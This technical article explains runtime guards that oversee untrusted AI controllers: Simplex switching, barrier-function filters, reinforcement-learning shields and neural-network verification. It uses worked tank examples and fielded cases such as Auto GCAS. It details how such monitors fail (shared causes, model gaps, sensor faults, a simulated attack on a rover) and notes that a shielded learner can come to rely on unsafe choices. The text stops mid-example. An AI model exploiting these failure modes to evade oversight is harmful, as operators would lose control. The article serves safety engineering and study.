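| Unsafe actions with a shared cause | Accidents a year, guard fails 1 in 1,000 | Accidents a year, guard fails 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.0011 |
| 1% | 0.011 | 0.0101 |
| 5% | 0.051 | 0.0501 |

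With a 5% share, making the guard ten times as reliable would make almost no difference. Giving the guard its own gauge would help more.

Littlewood and Rushby account for shared causes of failure by adding a term, C, to their bound, which becomes roughly C + p_A × p_B. They suggest one in 100,000 as a cautious value for C. In their example, this doubles the bound from one failure in 100,000 demands to one in 50,000. If p_A and p_B were both one in 10,000, their product would be one in 100 million, but adding C would bring the total to about one in 100,000. British assessors often reject claims of a failure probability below about that level, because they always have some doubt about the requirements.

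Two channels can share things that are less visible than a sensor. On 8 February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although the other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps that moved fuel between the tanks. Both computers had known faults, and the aircraft used whichever one had the better health rating, but that one could not send its commands to the pumps. A separate unit monitored the fuel levels and could raise a warning, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew declared an emergency and landed at Amsterdam.

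Littlewood and Rushby trace both the failed pumping and the ignored warning to a bad rule for judging whether a fuel computer was healthy. The guard depended on the system it was guarding, probably because its designers wanted to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby would have preferred a monitor that checked how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which could have raised the alarm much earlier in the flight.

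Testing cannot settle whether two channels are independent. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail about once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in ten million hours. Testers could run them for 100 years and would probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would estimate a system failure rate several hundred times too low. Engineers have to argue for independence from the design instead, by tracing each sensor, power supply, computer and assumption the guard shares with the AI component. They can do this fairly completely for a guard with one switch and one valve.

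### How often the guard has to act

A guard's rating also depends on how often it has to act. The AI component in the example, with one unsafe action a year, is already at the limit for the SIL bands, and a component that commands a dangerous pump speed every week is far beyond it.

The accident rate depends on how the guard fails. Suppose the guard has a 0.2% chance each year of developing a hidden fault, and staff test it annually. A fault stays hidden for half a year on average, so the guard is out of order 0.1% of the time, which might be the basis for a rating of one failure in 1,000 demands. But if the AI takes an unsafe action every week, a fault will almost always cause an accident before the annual test finds it. The accident rate then approaches 0.002 a year, the rate at which the guard develops faults, and the test gives almost no protection. If the guard's valve instead sticks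 once in every 1,000 closures, 52 closures a year lead to 0.052 accidents. Multiplying the rating by the number of demands gives 0.052 in both cases, which is right for the sticking valve but about 26 times too high for the hidden fault.

An AI component can also reduce the number of demands on the guard if it holds the process steadier than the old controller did. Operators can find out only by counting how often the guard acts before and after the controller is replaced.

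Some of those interventions will be spurious trips, which can themselves be dangerous. On 12 May 1997, an Airbus A300 flying as American Airlines Flight 903 went into a series of stalls. According to Littlewood and Rushby, a monitor classed any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as implausible and registered a failed data connection. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, and the monitor triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor had worked exactly as specified, which is why Littlewood and Rushby warn that even a perfect monitor is only as good as the property it monitors. They suggest that a monitor whose false alarms are this harmful may need a chance of imperfection as low as one in a million, compared with one in 1,000 for a monitor that might miss a danger.

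### Guards and defence in depth for AI

Rushby later applied this reasoning to AI with Robin Bloomfield in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025). They want engineers to treat AI components as untrusted black boxes and check them from outside. They call the goal "safe use of AI" as opposed to "safe AI", and they consider it intractable to make an opaque model trustworthy in itself.

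Their earlier paper says a guard suits tasks where checking a result is simpler than producing it. At the tank, for example, noticing that the petrol has reached a mark is easier than choosing an efficient pump speed. Often a few outside measurements are enough. A doctor can monitor an animal's health from its temperature, breathing and heart rate without a detailed model of its organs, and operators can monitor a reactor core from a handful of flows, temperatures and pressures. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection so that no single failure can cause an accident. The guard may itself have a guard. They write that extra layers probably make a system much safer, but that it is very difficult to say by how much, because nobody can assume that the layers fail independently.

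A guard makes it unnecessary to prove that the AI component is extremely reliable, but the component's actual reliability still matters. The number of accidents is proportional to the number of unsafe actions, so halving those actions halves the accidents. Where shared causes dominate, as in the bottom row of the table, this prevents far more accidents than improving the guard's own reliability. The arithmetic therefore only partly supports the advice to stop trying to make the model itself trustworthy.

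The argument for guards is weakest where they have to interpret a complicated scene. A switch can detect when petrol reaches nine metres, but no simple switch can tell whether the shape ahead of a car is a child. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a guard for perception may itself need AI, and ask that it be diverse from the system it checks and demonstrably more reliable. A guard that relies on a learned model of the world has a similar problem, since Zheng and colleagues warn that sensor noise and unfamiliar conditions carry over into the model. Nobody can plausibly call such a guard perfect, so Littlewood and Rushby's bound no longer applies. Its developers have to show its reliability mainly by testing, which takes about 3/p failure-free trials.

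## How a guard overrides an AI controller

A guard has to step in while it is still possible to prevent the harm. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no brakes can stop it in time. A petrol tank a centimetre from overflowing with the pump at full speed is in much the same position.

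Engineers work with a safety envelope, the set of states and actions within which it is still possible to prevent harm. If a car can brake at a rate a and is a distance d from a wall, its speed v is inside the envelope only when v² ≤ 2ad. Better brakes make the envelope larger, so its size depends on the equipment used to prevent harm as well as on the hazard.

Three designs for keeping an AI component inside an envelope are in common use.

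| Design | What the guard reads | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | The state of the system, and often the AI's command | Passes the command on, or hands control to a fallback controller | The fallback controller needs more time or space than the designers assumed |
| Barrier-function filter | The state and the AI's command | Replaces an unsafe command with the nearest safe one | The equipment responds more slowly than the filter's model |
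| Shield | The state and the recent actions | Offers the AI only permitted actions, or replaces a forbidden one | The real system does something the model left out |

All three also fail if a sensor misleads them or the designers forgot a rule.

### Simplex: switching to a fallback controller

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture in a 2001 article. According to Crenshaw (2008), it pairs a safe algorithm with a more capable one, and the system gets the benefits of both.

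*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with a program that sorts lists. A fast, complicated, unverified program sorts the list first. It can rearrange the items but can't add, change or delete any, and a small checker then confirms the order in one pass. If the result is wrong or late, a slow program that engineers have proved correct sorts the list instead, so the user always gets a correctly sorted list, even when the fast program fails.

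Controlling a machine is harder, because often nobody can say whether a particular pump speed is correct. Sha's guard instead checks where a command would lead. It rejects any command that might take the system to a state from which the simpler, trusted fallback controller could not recover, and allows all others, including bad ones. At each check, a Simplex guard goes through four steps.

1. It receives the sensor readings and the AI component's proposed command.
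2. It predicts the state the system would be in at the next check if it carried out the command.
3. It works out whether the fallback controller could still prevent harm from that state.
4. If so, it passes the command on. If not, it switches control to the fallback controller.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has two sets of flight control software. The normal software is complex and optimised for the aircraft. The secondary software is based on rules that Boeing developed for the 747 and that had been in use for over 25 years. The normal software should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary software can handle.

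For the petrol tank, the fallback controller only has to close the inlet valve and stop the pump. Suppose the tank overflows at 10.0 metres and the level can rise by at most 0.02 metres a second. The guard checks the level every second, its gauge may be wrong by 0.05 metres, and stopping the inflow takes 15 seconds. The guard then needs a margin for each of these:

0.05 + (1 × 0.02) + (15 × 0.02) = 0.37 metres

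The guard therefore has to switch when the gauge reads 10.0 − 0.37 = 9.63 metres. In the worst case, the gauge reads just under 9.63 at one check while the true level is almost 9.68. A second later the level is 9.70 and the guard acts. The petrol rises another 0.30 metres while the valve closes, and stops at the brim. If the valve has aged and now takes 20 seconds to close, the same sequence ends in a spill, even though the guard's logic hasn't changed.

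A fixed mark is set for the fastest possible rise, even when the tank is filling slowly. The guard can instead simulate an emergency stop from the current state at every check. If the AI component commands a rise of 0.005 metres a second, the margin shrinks to 0.05 + (16 × 0.005) = 0.13 metres, and the guard can let the tank fill to 9.87 metres. But the guard then relies on the actual flow matching the command. Hobbs and colleagues add that such predictions get less accurate the further ahead they extend.

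### Barrier-function filters: changing the command

Simplex takes control away from the AI component entirely. A barrier-function filter leaves the AI in control and changes its command as little as necessary. Engineers first choose a function, h, that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. At the tank, h can simply be the remaining height, 10.0 minus the level. The filter then limits how fast h may shrink:

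dh/dt ≥ −α × h

*Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) gives the usual form of the filter, which picks the command closest to the requested one among those that satisfy this rule. If the system starts inside the safe region and the filter can always find such a command, the system never leaves.

With α set to 0.05 per second, the level may rise each second by at most 0.05 times the remaining height. The table shows what happens if the AI component keeps commanding 0.02 metres per second.

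| Level (m) | Remaining height (m) | Fastest permitted rise (m/s) | Rise after filtering (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 9.6 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 9.8 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filter does nothing below 9.6 metres and slows the filling more as the water rises above that level. α sets how early this starts. The filter would begin to act at 9.96 metres if α were 0.5, and at 6 metres if it were 0.005. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a similar setting that changes a filter from a permissive one to one that intervenes early.

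The calculation assumes that the flow changes the instant the filter changes the command. If every change instead takes 15 seconds to reach the tank, the filter still first acts at 9.6 metres, but petrol keeps arriving at the old rate and brings the level to 9.9 metres. The reductions then start to take effect, but the tank still overflows about 21 seconds after the filter first acted.

The filter is sound in principle, but its model has to include the delay. One simple remedy is to lower its limit from 10.0 to 9.63 metres, so that it commands a complete stop at the same level as the Simplex guard. This gives up the extra 37 centimetres, and the remaining advantage is a gentler approach to the limit.

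### Shields: working out permitted actions in advance

A single limit can't express rules about the order and timing of actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a guard for such rules, called a shield. It was meant for AI components that learn by trial and error and might try something dangerous while learning.

Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the inlet valve is open, and up to 1 litre flows out. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each position for at least three seconds. Temporal logic, a notation for rules about time, writes "always" as G and "at the next step" as X. With steps of one second, the rule for a valve that has just closed is

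G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

In words, whenever the valve is open and then closes, it must stay closed for two more seconds.

Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield before the AI component starts work.

1. They turn the rules into a state machine, a diagram of situations and the steps between them.
2. They build a second, coarse state machine of everything the tank might do, such as the fastest and slowest possible flows.
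3. They combine the two into a game. One player chooses the valve position and the other chooses how the water behaves. For the hot-water tank, the game has 602 states.
4. They find all the states from which the valve player can avoid breaking a rule forever, whatever the water does.
5. The shield permits an action only if it is sure to lead to one of those states.

The resulting shield prevents the AI component from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. This limit is not written in any rule, but it follows from the rules because a valve that opens must stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres. A tank at 93 litres would then reach at most 99, but one at 94 could reach 100, which is not allowed.

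A shield can give the AI component a list of permitted actions to choose from, or it can check the AI's choice and replace it if necessary. The second kind also works with a finished model that wasn't designed to work with a shield. When a shield replaces an action during training, developers can penalise the forbidden choice or give it the reward that the replacement earned. If they give it the replacement's reward, Alshiekh and colleagues expect unsafe choices to become part of the AI's normal strategy, since the shield makes them harmless. The shield then has to stay in place permanently and act far more often, and the accident rate can grow with the number of demands on the guard.

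The proof covers only tanks that behave like the model. If a burst of pressure pushes in 3 litres a second, the shield may let the valve open at 93 litres and the tank can overflow. Alshiekh and colleagues count such cases as wins for the controller when they solve the game, because the controller only has to work in environments that match the model.

### A pendulum and a rover with neural networks

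In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built two machines to find out how Simplex works with neural networks. In both, a single chip ran two isolated systems, one with the neural network on ordinary Linux and the other with the guard and the fallback controller. The researchers treated the network as untrustworthy from the start.

The first machine balances a pole upright at the end of a rotating arm. An evolutionary algorithm tuned the network's 769 parameters in simulation, and a simple conventional controller served as the fallback. Every 2 milliseconds, the guard combined the angles and speeds of the arm and pole into one number, which is 0 when the pole is perfectly balanced. The fallback controller should be able to recover as long as this number is below 1. The guard switched to the fallback when the number reached 1 and returned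 control to the network only when it fell below 0.1. The guard also checked that the network's outputs arrived on time.

When someone pushed the pole hard, the network drove the system towards instability. The guard switched to the fallback controller, which steadied the pole, and the network then took over again. The slowest of 10,000 measured control cycles took 3.98 milliseconds, just under the 4-millisecond deadline.

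The guard left out the Simplex method's step of predicting the pole's next state. It checked only the current state, so a single bad command could in theory have moved the pole beyond recovery before the next check. Nesti and colleagues accepted this risk because computing time was limited and their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious. The omission never caused a problem in their tests.

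The second machine was a small rover with a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. It drove through about 20 metres of laboratory corridor. Its guard used only the lidar and divided the space around the rover into three zones. The guard limited the speed to 1.5 metres a second when an obstacle was in the outer zone, and to 1 metre a second when one was in the middle zone. If an obstacle was in the inner zone, the guard stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the guard sent a stop command within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle. The researchers also simulated an attacker who doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved between the walls, but the guard slowed it down and it finished the course without a collision or an emergency stop.

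These tests show that the design can work at realistic speeds, but they are single runs and give little evidence of how often it would fail. Nesti and colleagues also made the side zones smaller than the rover's full speed would require, because larger ones would have caused many false stops in a corridor two metres wide. They considered this acceptable because the network's speed commands never exceeded 1 metre a second. The safety of the side zones therefore depends partly on the network they guard against keeping to that limit, which it no longer did under the simulated attack.

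Simplex may soon be used with larger AI models too. Zheng and colleagues want to use large general-purpose models in vehicles and drones, but they would not let the models control the machine directly and would put a Simplex layer underneath.

### Letting the guard use the AI's outputs

A guard that has little information about its surroundings has to be conservative. Perception Simplex, a 2024 design for cars, uses a conventional lidar program to look for obstacles the AI component has missed. Engineers can prove that the program detects any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance, and can use this to calculate a speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the program can't detect lane markings, so it may bring the car to a full stop for an obstacle in the next lane.

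The AI component also detects lanes, but safety standards normally forbid a guard from using such information because nobody can verify it. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) argues that a guard may use it under certain conditions. The most important condition limits how faults can spread. Because the guard checks the AI's obstacle detection, it may use another AI output only if the function producing that output neither feeds into obstacle detection nor relies on it. The paper treats lane detection as independent in this sense. It forbids outputs from any earlier step that obstacle detection relies on, since one error there could cause errors in both the AI component and the guard. It also excludes outputs from later steps, because using them would create a loop that its proof doesn't cover.

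When the guard has lane information, it brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes, and ignores the rest. Bansal and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator, running each design ten times in each situation. They made the AI component miss a stationary obstacle in every run.

| Design | Obstacle in own lane: collisions | Obstacle near the lane: routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
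|---|---|---|---|
| AI component alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

Neither guarded design completed a route when the obstacle was in the car's lane, because each run ended when the car stopped. Bansal and colleagues therefore used another simulator to test a second link, in which the guard reported the obstacle to the AI component and let it plan again before forcing a stop. With this link, the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

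The new design is riskier than the old one when both lane and obstacle detection fail. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane error alone leads to an unsafe plan, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the chance that the lane error misleads the guard. The probability of an unsafe plan is then

- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no guard,
- f₁ with Perception Simplex,
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with Synergistic Simplex.

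If f₁ is 0.2 and the other two are 0.5, these come to 60%, 20% and 40%. Bansal and colleagues reply that a car with wrong lane information is in danger anyway, and that neither guarded design is claimed to be safe in that case. They compare wrong lane information to brake failure, which is also handled outside Simplex designs.

The argument is sound under its own assumptions, but it depends on how often the two errors occur together. In the simulation, one neural network produced both the lanes and the obstacle detections from the same camera and lidar. Fog or a dirty lens could cause errors in both at once, and the definition of independence doesn't exclude this because it covers only whether one function feeds into the other. The proof also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles don't move towards the car. Synergistic Simplex is a promising way to reduce unnecessary stops, but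 the evidence for its safety is so far limited to a simulator without traffic.

### Guards in service

The best-documented guard of this kind overrides human pilots rather than an AI controller. The US Air Force began fitting F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in 2014. The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow in an emergency recovery, rolling level and pulling up. If that path comes too close to the terrain, Auto GCAS takes control and performs the recovery.

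In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a tight turn. Hobbs and colleagues report that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor radioed the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system works without any information about why the pilot is flying towards the ground, so it could also guard an AI component that nobody understands.

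*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, by Google and its AI company DeepMind, describes an AI component that took over the cooling of some Google data centres in 2018. Every five minutes, it used neural networks to predict the effects of different settings and chose the most efficient ones that met the safety constraints. The local control system then checked the settings against the operators' own limits before applying them. If the AI component had to give up control, conventional rules took over. The companies reported average energy savings of about 30%. In 2022, they reported savings of about 9% and 13% from trials of reinforcement learning at two commercial sites, run with the building-equipment company Trane. A guard works well for cooling because temperatures change slowly and the old controls can take over at any time.

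A fallback system for driving is far more complicated than a valve that closes, because it has to interpret the road for itself. NVIDIA announced in January 2026 that its driver-assistance software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs a learned system beside a conventional, rule-based one. According to its chief executive, Jensen Huang, an evaluator switches to the conventional system when confidence in the learned one is too low. Sha's test instead checks whether the fallback controller can still recover. An AI component can be wrong even when its confidence is high, so a good confidence score is weaker evidence of safety than a proven stopping distance.

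Engineers are proposing a stricter arrangement for particle accelerators and nuclear plants. *Industry Needs for ML in Safety Critical Systems* (Servan-Schreiber and Lacaze, 2026), presented in July at SLAC, a US accelerator laboratory, describes one. The AI component may only propose actions, and it does so much more slowly than the machine can react. Software simulates every proposal before anyone sees it. A deterministic safety layer must explicitly approve each action before it reaches the plant, much as a gate might check each command from a language-model agent. The AI starts as an adviser, then acts under supervision, and becomes autonomous only as evidence accumulates.

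Servan-Schreiber and Lacaze, who work for the nuclear technology company Transmutex, say they have been "deploying and pitching" such systems at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland and at nuclear fuel-cycle facilities. They don't say which of these have been deployed, and their abstract gives no results. The arrangement makes sense for adjustments that can wait, but it gives up the speed that is often the reason for using AI.

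### Wide margins and spurious trips

Every guard prevents some actions that would have been safe. The tank's margin of 37 centimetres takes up 3.7% of its height. If the inflow took 60 seconds to stop, the margin would be 1.27 metres. For more complicated machines, engineers often can't calculate the safety envelope exactly and have to use a smaller one that they can prove is safe. Hobbs and colleagues warn that this envelope may be much smaller than the real one.

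Better equipment is often the cheapest remedy. A perfect gauge would free up 5 centimetres of the tank, while a valve that stopped the inflow in 5 seconds would free up 20. The guard can also simulate the recovery at every check, as Auto GCAS does, so that it doesn't always have to assume the worst case.

A guard that checks often has many chances to be wrong. Suppose the tank's gauge gives a falsely high reading once in a million checks. At one check a second, that causes about 32 spurious trips a year. If the guard waits for two high readings in a row, and the errors are independent, spurious trips practically disappear. The extra second uses up 2 centimetres of margin. But the errors may not be independent. A gauge stuck at a high reading will be wrong at every check, so waiting for a second reading won't help.

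People stop using guards that interrupt them for no reason. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second, and preventing collisions third. In a 1995 study, test pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remained to start a successful recovery, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

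Pilots can also choose a mode with smaller margins for low flying, or switch Auto GCAS off. Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch increased pilots' trust. A guard for an AI component doesn't need the AI's trust, so on that count it can raise more false alarms than a guard for a pilot. But the plant's managers still lose production with every trip, and they can have the guard adjusted or removed.

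The right balance depends on how much harm false alarms and missed detections each cause. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors, where a false alarm only makes people wait or take the stairs, but a missed detection may injure someone. Lift designers can therefore accept many false alarms.

### Harm from the override itself

If a guard returns control as soon as the danger has passed, the AI component may go straight back to the limit, and the two controllers then alternate rapidly, which engineers call chatter. In the tank example, chatter would wear out the valve. In a faster system, it can cause instability even if each controller is stable alone.

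The usual remedy for chatter is to set a lower threshold for returning control than for taking it away, as Nesti and colleagues did with the pendulum. The tank's guard could take over at 9.63 metres and return control once the level had dropped to 9.3 metres. Some guards keep control until a person has found the cause and reset them, which also stops the chatter but may leave the system on its fallback controller for hours.

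Barrier-function filters avoid sudden switches, but *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that a controller that reliably reaches its target may no longer do so once a filter changes its commands. For example, if a robot's target is directly behind a pillar, the controller commands forward motion, the smallest safe change is to stop, and the robot stays in front of the pillar forever. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, along with cases in which the system circles endlessly. A stuck robot doesn't hit anything, but it can create a new hazard, such as a blocked fire exit. Behaviour depends on the combination of controller and filter, so engineers have to test the two together. This weakens one of the main attractions of a guard, that it works with any AI component.

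When a system has several guards, one may force it to breach another's limit. An aircraft might have one guard against hitting the ground and another against entering forbidden airspace. If both dangers arise at once, a simple system avoids the ground first, because that danger is more serious, and may enter the forbidden airspace. A combined guard could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but Hobbs and colleagues note that integrating the guards adds a lot of cost and development time.

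### Systems with no safe state

The tank is an easy case because its fallback controller can close a valve and leave it closed. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so engineers have found several substitutes for a safe state, each with its own limits.

A guard can fall back on a pattern of movement that the system can safely repeat. A fixed-wing aircraft can circle in clear airspace, and a spacecraft can wait in an orbit that keeps it away from others. The guard allows an action only if the aircraft could still reach such a circle afterwards. This works until the fuel runs out, so Hobbs and colleagues include the remaining fuel in the state that the guard protects in one of their spacecraft examples.

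Auto GCAS briefly takes control to fly the aircraft away from the ground, then returns control to the pilot. This helps only if a pilot or another controller can fly the aircraft afterwards. The recovery can also be dangerous, so the system doesn't activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. An AI component would be unguarded in those situations unless the designers added other protection.

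A third approach is to keep a complete plan in reserve. Before each action, the guard checks that it has a safe path from the resulting state to a place where the system can remain. If the fallback controller fails to find a new path, the system follows the last one that passed the check. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the fallback controller can be as opaque as the AI component, or even be a neural network, because the guard checks every path it proposes. Engineers must instead trust the model that the guard uses for checking. In a changing environment, the stored path may also no longer be safe, for example if another aircraft has flown into it.

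An electricity grid under heavy load is even harder to guard. Disconnecting an overloaded line protects that line but moves its load to other lines, which may then be overloaded too. A spurious trip at the tank would only delay a delivery, but on a grid it can help cause a regional blackout. On 14 August 2003, a protective relay disconnected a major transmission line in Ohio that had no fault, because heavy load and low voltage had produced readings similar to those of a short circuit. The US-Canadian task force that investigated found that the loss of this line triggered the uncontrolled spread of the blackout, which reached about 50 million people.

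Grid engineers argue that a guard can cause a smaller harm to prevent a larger one. When grid frequency falls too far, automatic relays cut off some customers so that the rest keep their supply. A guard for a grid-balancing AI component could also reject the AI's commands and return to conventional control, without disconnecting anything. But the conventional controller must be able to cope with the state in which the AI has left the grid, which may be much closer to its limits than human operators would have allowed.

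For systems like these, the fallback has to be a full controller that can run the system for hours, like the secondary software on the Boeing 777. The operator then has to build, test and maintain a complete conventional system as well as the AI component. This is practical where the conventional system already exists, as it did at Google's data centres. A new machine that only AI can control well may have no adequate fallback.

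## What can be verified about the guard and about the AI

Engineers verify a component by checking it against its specification, the exact statement of what it must or must not do. Tests check a sample of cases, while a mathematical proof checks every case the specification covers. Engineers can produce such a proof for a small guard but usually not for an AI component, although the exceptions are becoming more useful.

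### What a proof about the guard establishes

The petrol tank's Simplex guard needs two proofs. The first is about the program. It shows that whenever the gauge reads 9.63 metres or more at a check, the program orders the inlet valve to close. The second is about the tank, and shows that an order at that point comes early enough. It rests on the four assumptions behind the guard's margin: the gauge is wrong by at most 0.05 metres, the level rises by at most 0.02 metres a second, the inflow stops within 15 seconds, and the guard reads the gauge every second. If all four hold, the petrol never goes over the brim. In general, the argument has this form:

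correct readings + accurate model of the plant + correct program → no harm

A proof establishes the third item and the arrow. Engineers have to establish the first two items by other means, such as inspecting the gauge and timing the valve. If one of the assumptions is false, the tank can overflow even though the proof is valid.

### A gauge stuck at nine metres

If the gauge sticks at 9.0 metres while the tank fills at full speed, the real level passes 9.63 metres after about 32 seconds and reaches the brim after 50. The guard keeps reading 9.0 and leaves the valve open, as its specification requires.

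Engineers can add a rule to detect a stuck gauge. At full speed, the level rises by 0.2 metres in 10 seconds. Even if the gauge's error swings from one extreme to the other in that time, a working gauge must show a rise of at least 0.1 metres. The guard could therefore close the valve whenever the reading changes by less than 0.1 metres in 10 seconds. If the gauge stuck at 9.0 metres, the guard would act when the actual level reached about 9.2 metres, and the petrol would stop at about 9.5.

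With this rule, engineers would have to lower the mark by 20 centimetres, to 9.43 metres, because there is no time for another 10 seconds of filling if the gauge sticks just below 9.63 metres. The rule also depends on the filling speed. At a tenth of full speed, the level takes 100 seconds to rise by 0.2 metres, so the guard needs the pump's speed to distinguish a stuck gauge from a slow delivery. If that figure comes from the AI component, the guard is no longer independent.

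A second gauge of a different type avoids this problem, and the guard can close the valve when the two disagree. At Buncefield, the gauge stuck about two and a half hours before the petrol began to spill, which would have left plenty of time for either check.

### A missing rule, a changed plant and a changed guard

A specification can also leave out a hazard. When a valve closes quickly against a long column of moving liquid, the pressure behind it jumps and can burst a pipe. If the specification doesn't cover this, the tank's guard could prevent every overfill, as proved, but cause a leak in the pipeline when it closes the valve. A slower valve would reduce the pressure jump, but the guard would then need a larger margin.

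Engineers search for such cases in a hazard analysis, the third of eight steps in Bloomfield and Rushby's description of conventional safety engineering. In the fifth step, engineers check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard they found. Proving that the code is correct belongs to the seventh. Each new protection can bring hazards of its own. For example, a fire suppression system in an aircraft's electronics bay can itself fail. Engineers therefore repeat the analysis until it stops producing new requirements.

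Bloomfield and Rushby consider hazard analysis, the check of the requirements and the final safety argument the most important steps and the most prone to failure. They make this point in criticizing "Guaranteed Safe AI", a research proposal to give guarantees about an AI system by combining a safety specification, a model of the world and a verifier. They say the proposal explicitly addresses only three of the eight steps. The same criticism could be made of a developer who offers a proved guard but no hazard analysis.

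Changes to the plant can create another gap. Suppose the operator connects a larger pipeline, so the level can now rise by 0.04 metres a second. The margin should grow to 0.05 + (16 × 0.04) = 0.69 metres, so the guard should act at 9.31 metres. If nobody changes the mark, the level may be 9.72 metres when the guard acts, and enough petrol to raise it by another 0.60 metres arrives while the valve closes. The tank then overflows, even though the program and its proof have not changed.

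The guard can detect some of these changes. It can record the fastest rise in each delivery and the time each closure takes, and raise an alarm when either exceeds the value in the proof. It would detect the larger pipeline in the first minutes of a delivery and an ageing valve over several closures. This doesn't work for a hazard that nobody has listed, because nobody knows what to measure.

People can also change a guard on purpose. In 2017, attackers installed malware, later named Triton, on safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers entered a safe state and shut down the process, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intrusion. A proof applies only to the program that engineers checked, not to one that someone loads later. Plants therefore have to control who can reprogram a guard and check regularly that it still runs the verified version.

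### Guards that must recognise people

The tank's specification and sensor both use the level in metres. A car's camera supplies pixels, but engineers express safety requirements in terms of objects, positions and movements, as Zheng and colleagues point out. Something, usually a learned perception model, therefore has to translate the pixels into those terms first. The model might detect a pedestrian 12 metres ahead, and fixed logic would then brake for anyone within the stopping distance.

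Engineers can prove that the braking logic is correct, and the proof still holds when the car fails to brake because the model overlooked a pedestrian. This is the same problem as the stuck gauge, but much harder to solve. A gauge fails in a few known ways and staff can check it with a dipstick, whereas a perception model can fail on an enormous variety of scenes, and nobody has a list of them.

Zheng and colleagues want perception models to output each label with the evidence for it, its uncertainty, and where and for how long the observation is valid. When the conditions a model was built for no longer hold, it should output "unknown" instead of a guess, so that the rest of the system can respond cautiously.

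A method called conformal prediction can put statistical bounds on perception errors. Suppose engineers measure the model's distance error in 999 past cases and sort the results from smallest to largest. If the 950th is 0.8 metres, the next error has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 0.8 metres, provided the new case comes from the same conditions as the old ones. The guard can then treat every pedestrian as 0.8 metres closer than reported.

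But a 5% failure rate is far too high for a critical function. A bound that fails at most once in 10,000 cases requires at least 9,999 measured cases, and it may no longer hold in different weather or another city. The bound also applies only to people the perception model detects. A missed pedestrian has no reported distance to correct, so the guard can't protect them, however good its logic is.

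### Proving properties of a neural network

If a guard can't always avoid learned components, engineers might try to verify the neural network itself. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It originally used a table of more than two gigabytes that gave the best advice for each situation. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to replace the table, reducing storage to a few megabytes.

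Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading and the two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system picks the advice with the lowest score. Each network has 300 internal units in six layers and about 13,000 learned numbers, which is tiny by current standards.

In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University published Reluplex, a method that could prove properties of these networks. One property was that the network must never choose "clear of conflict" when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone at high speed. Nobody can test every combination of five continuously varying numbers, so Reluplex searches for a counterexample, an input within these ranges that breaks the rule. If it shows that none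 exists, it has proved the property.

The search is possible because each unit does something simple. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the result if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Engineers call this a rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

A toy network for the tank shows how a proof can work. Its input, x, is the distance of the level above or below its set point, between −1 and 1 metres. It calculates how far to move a valve:

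y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

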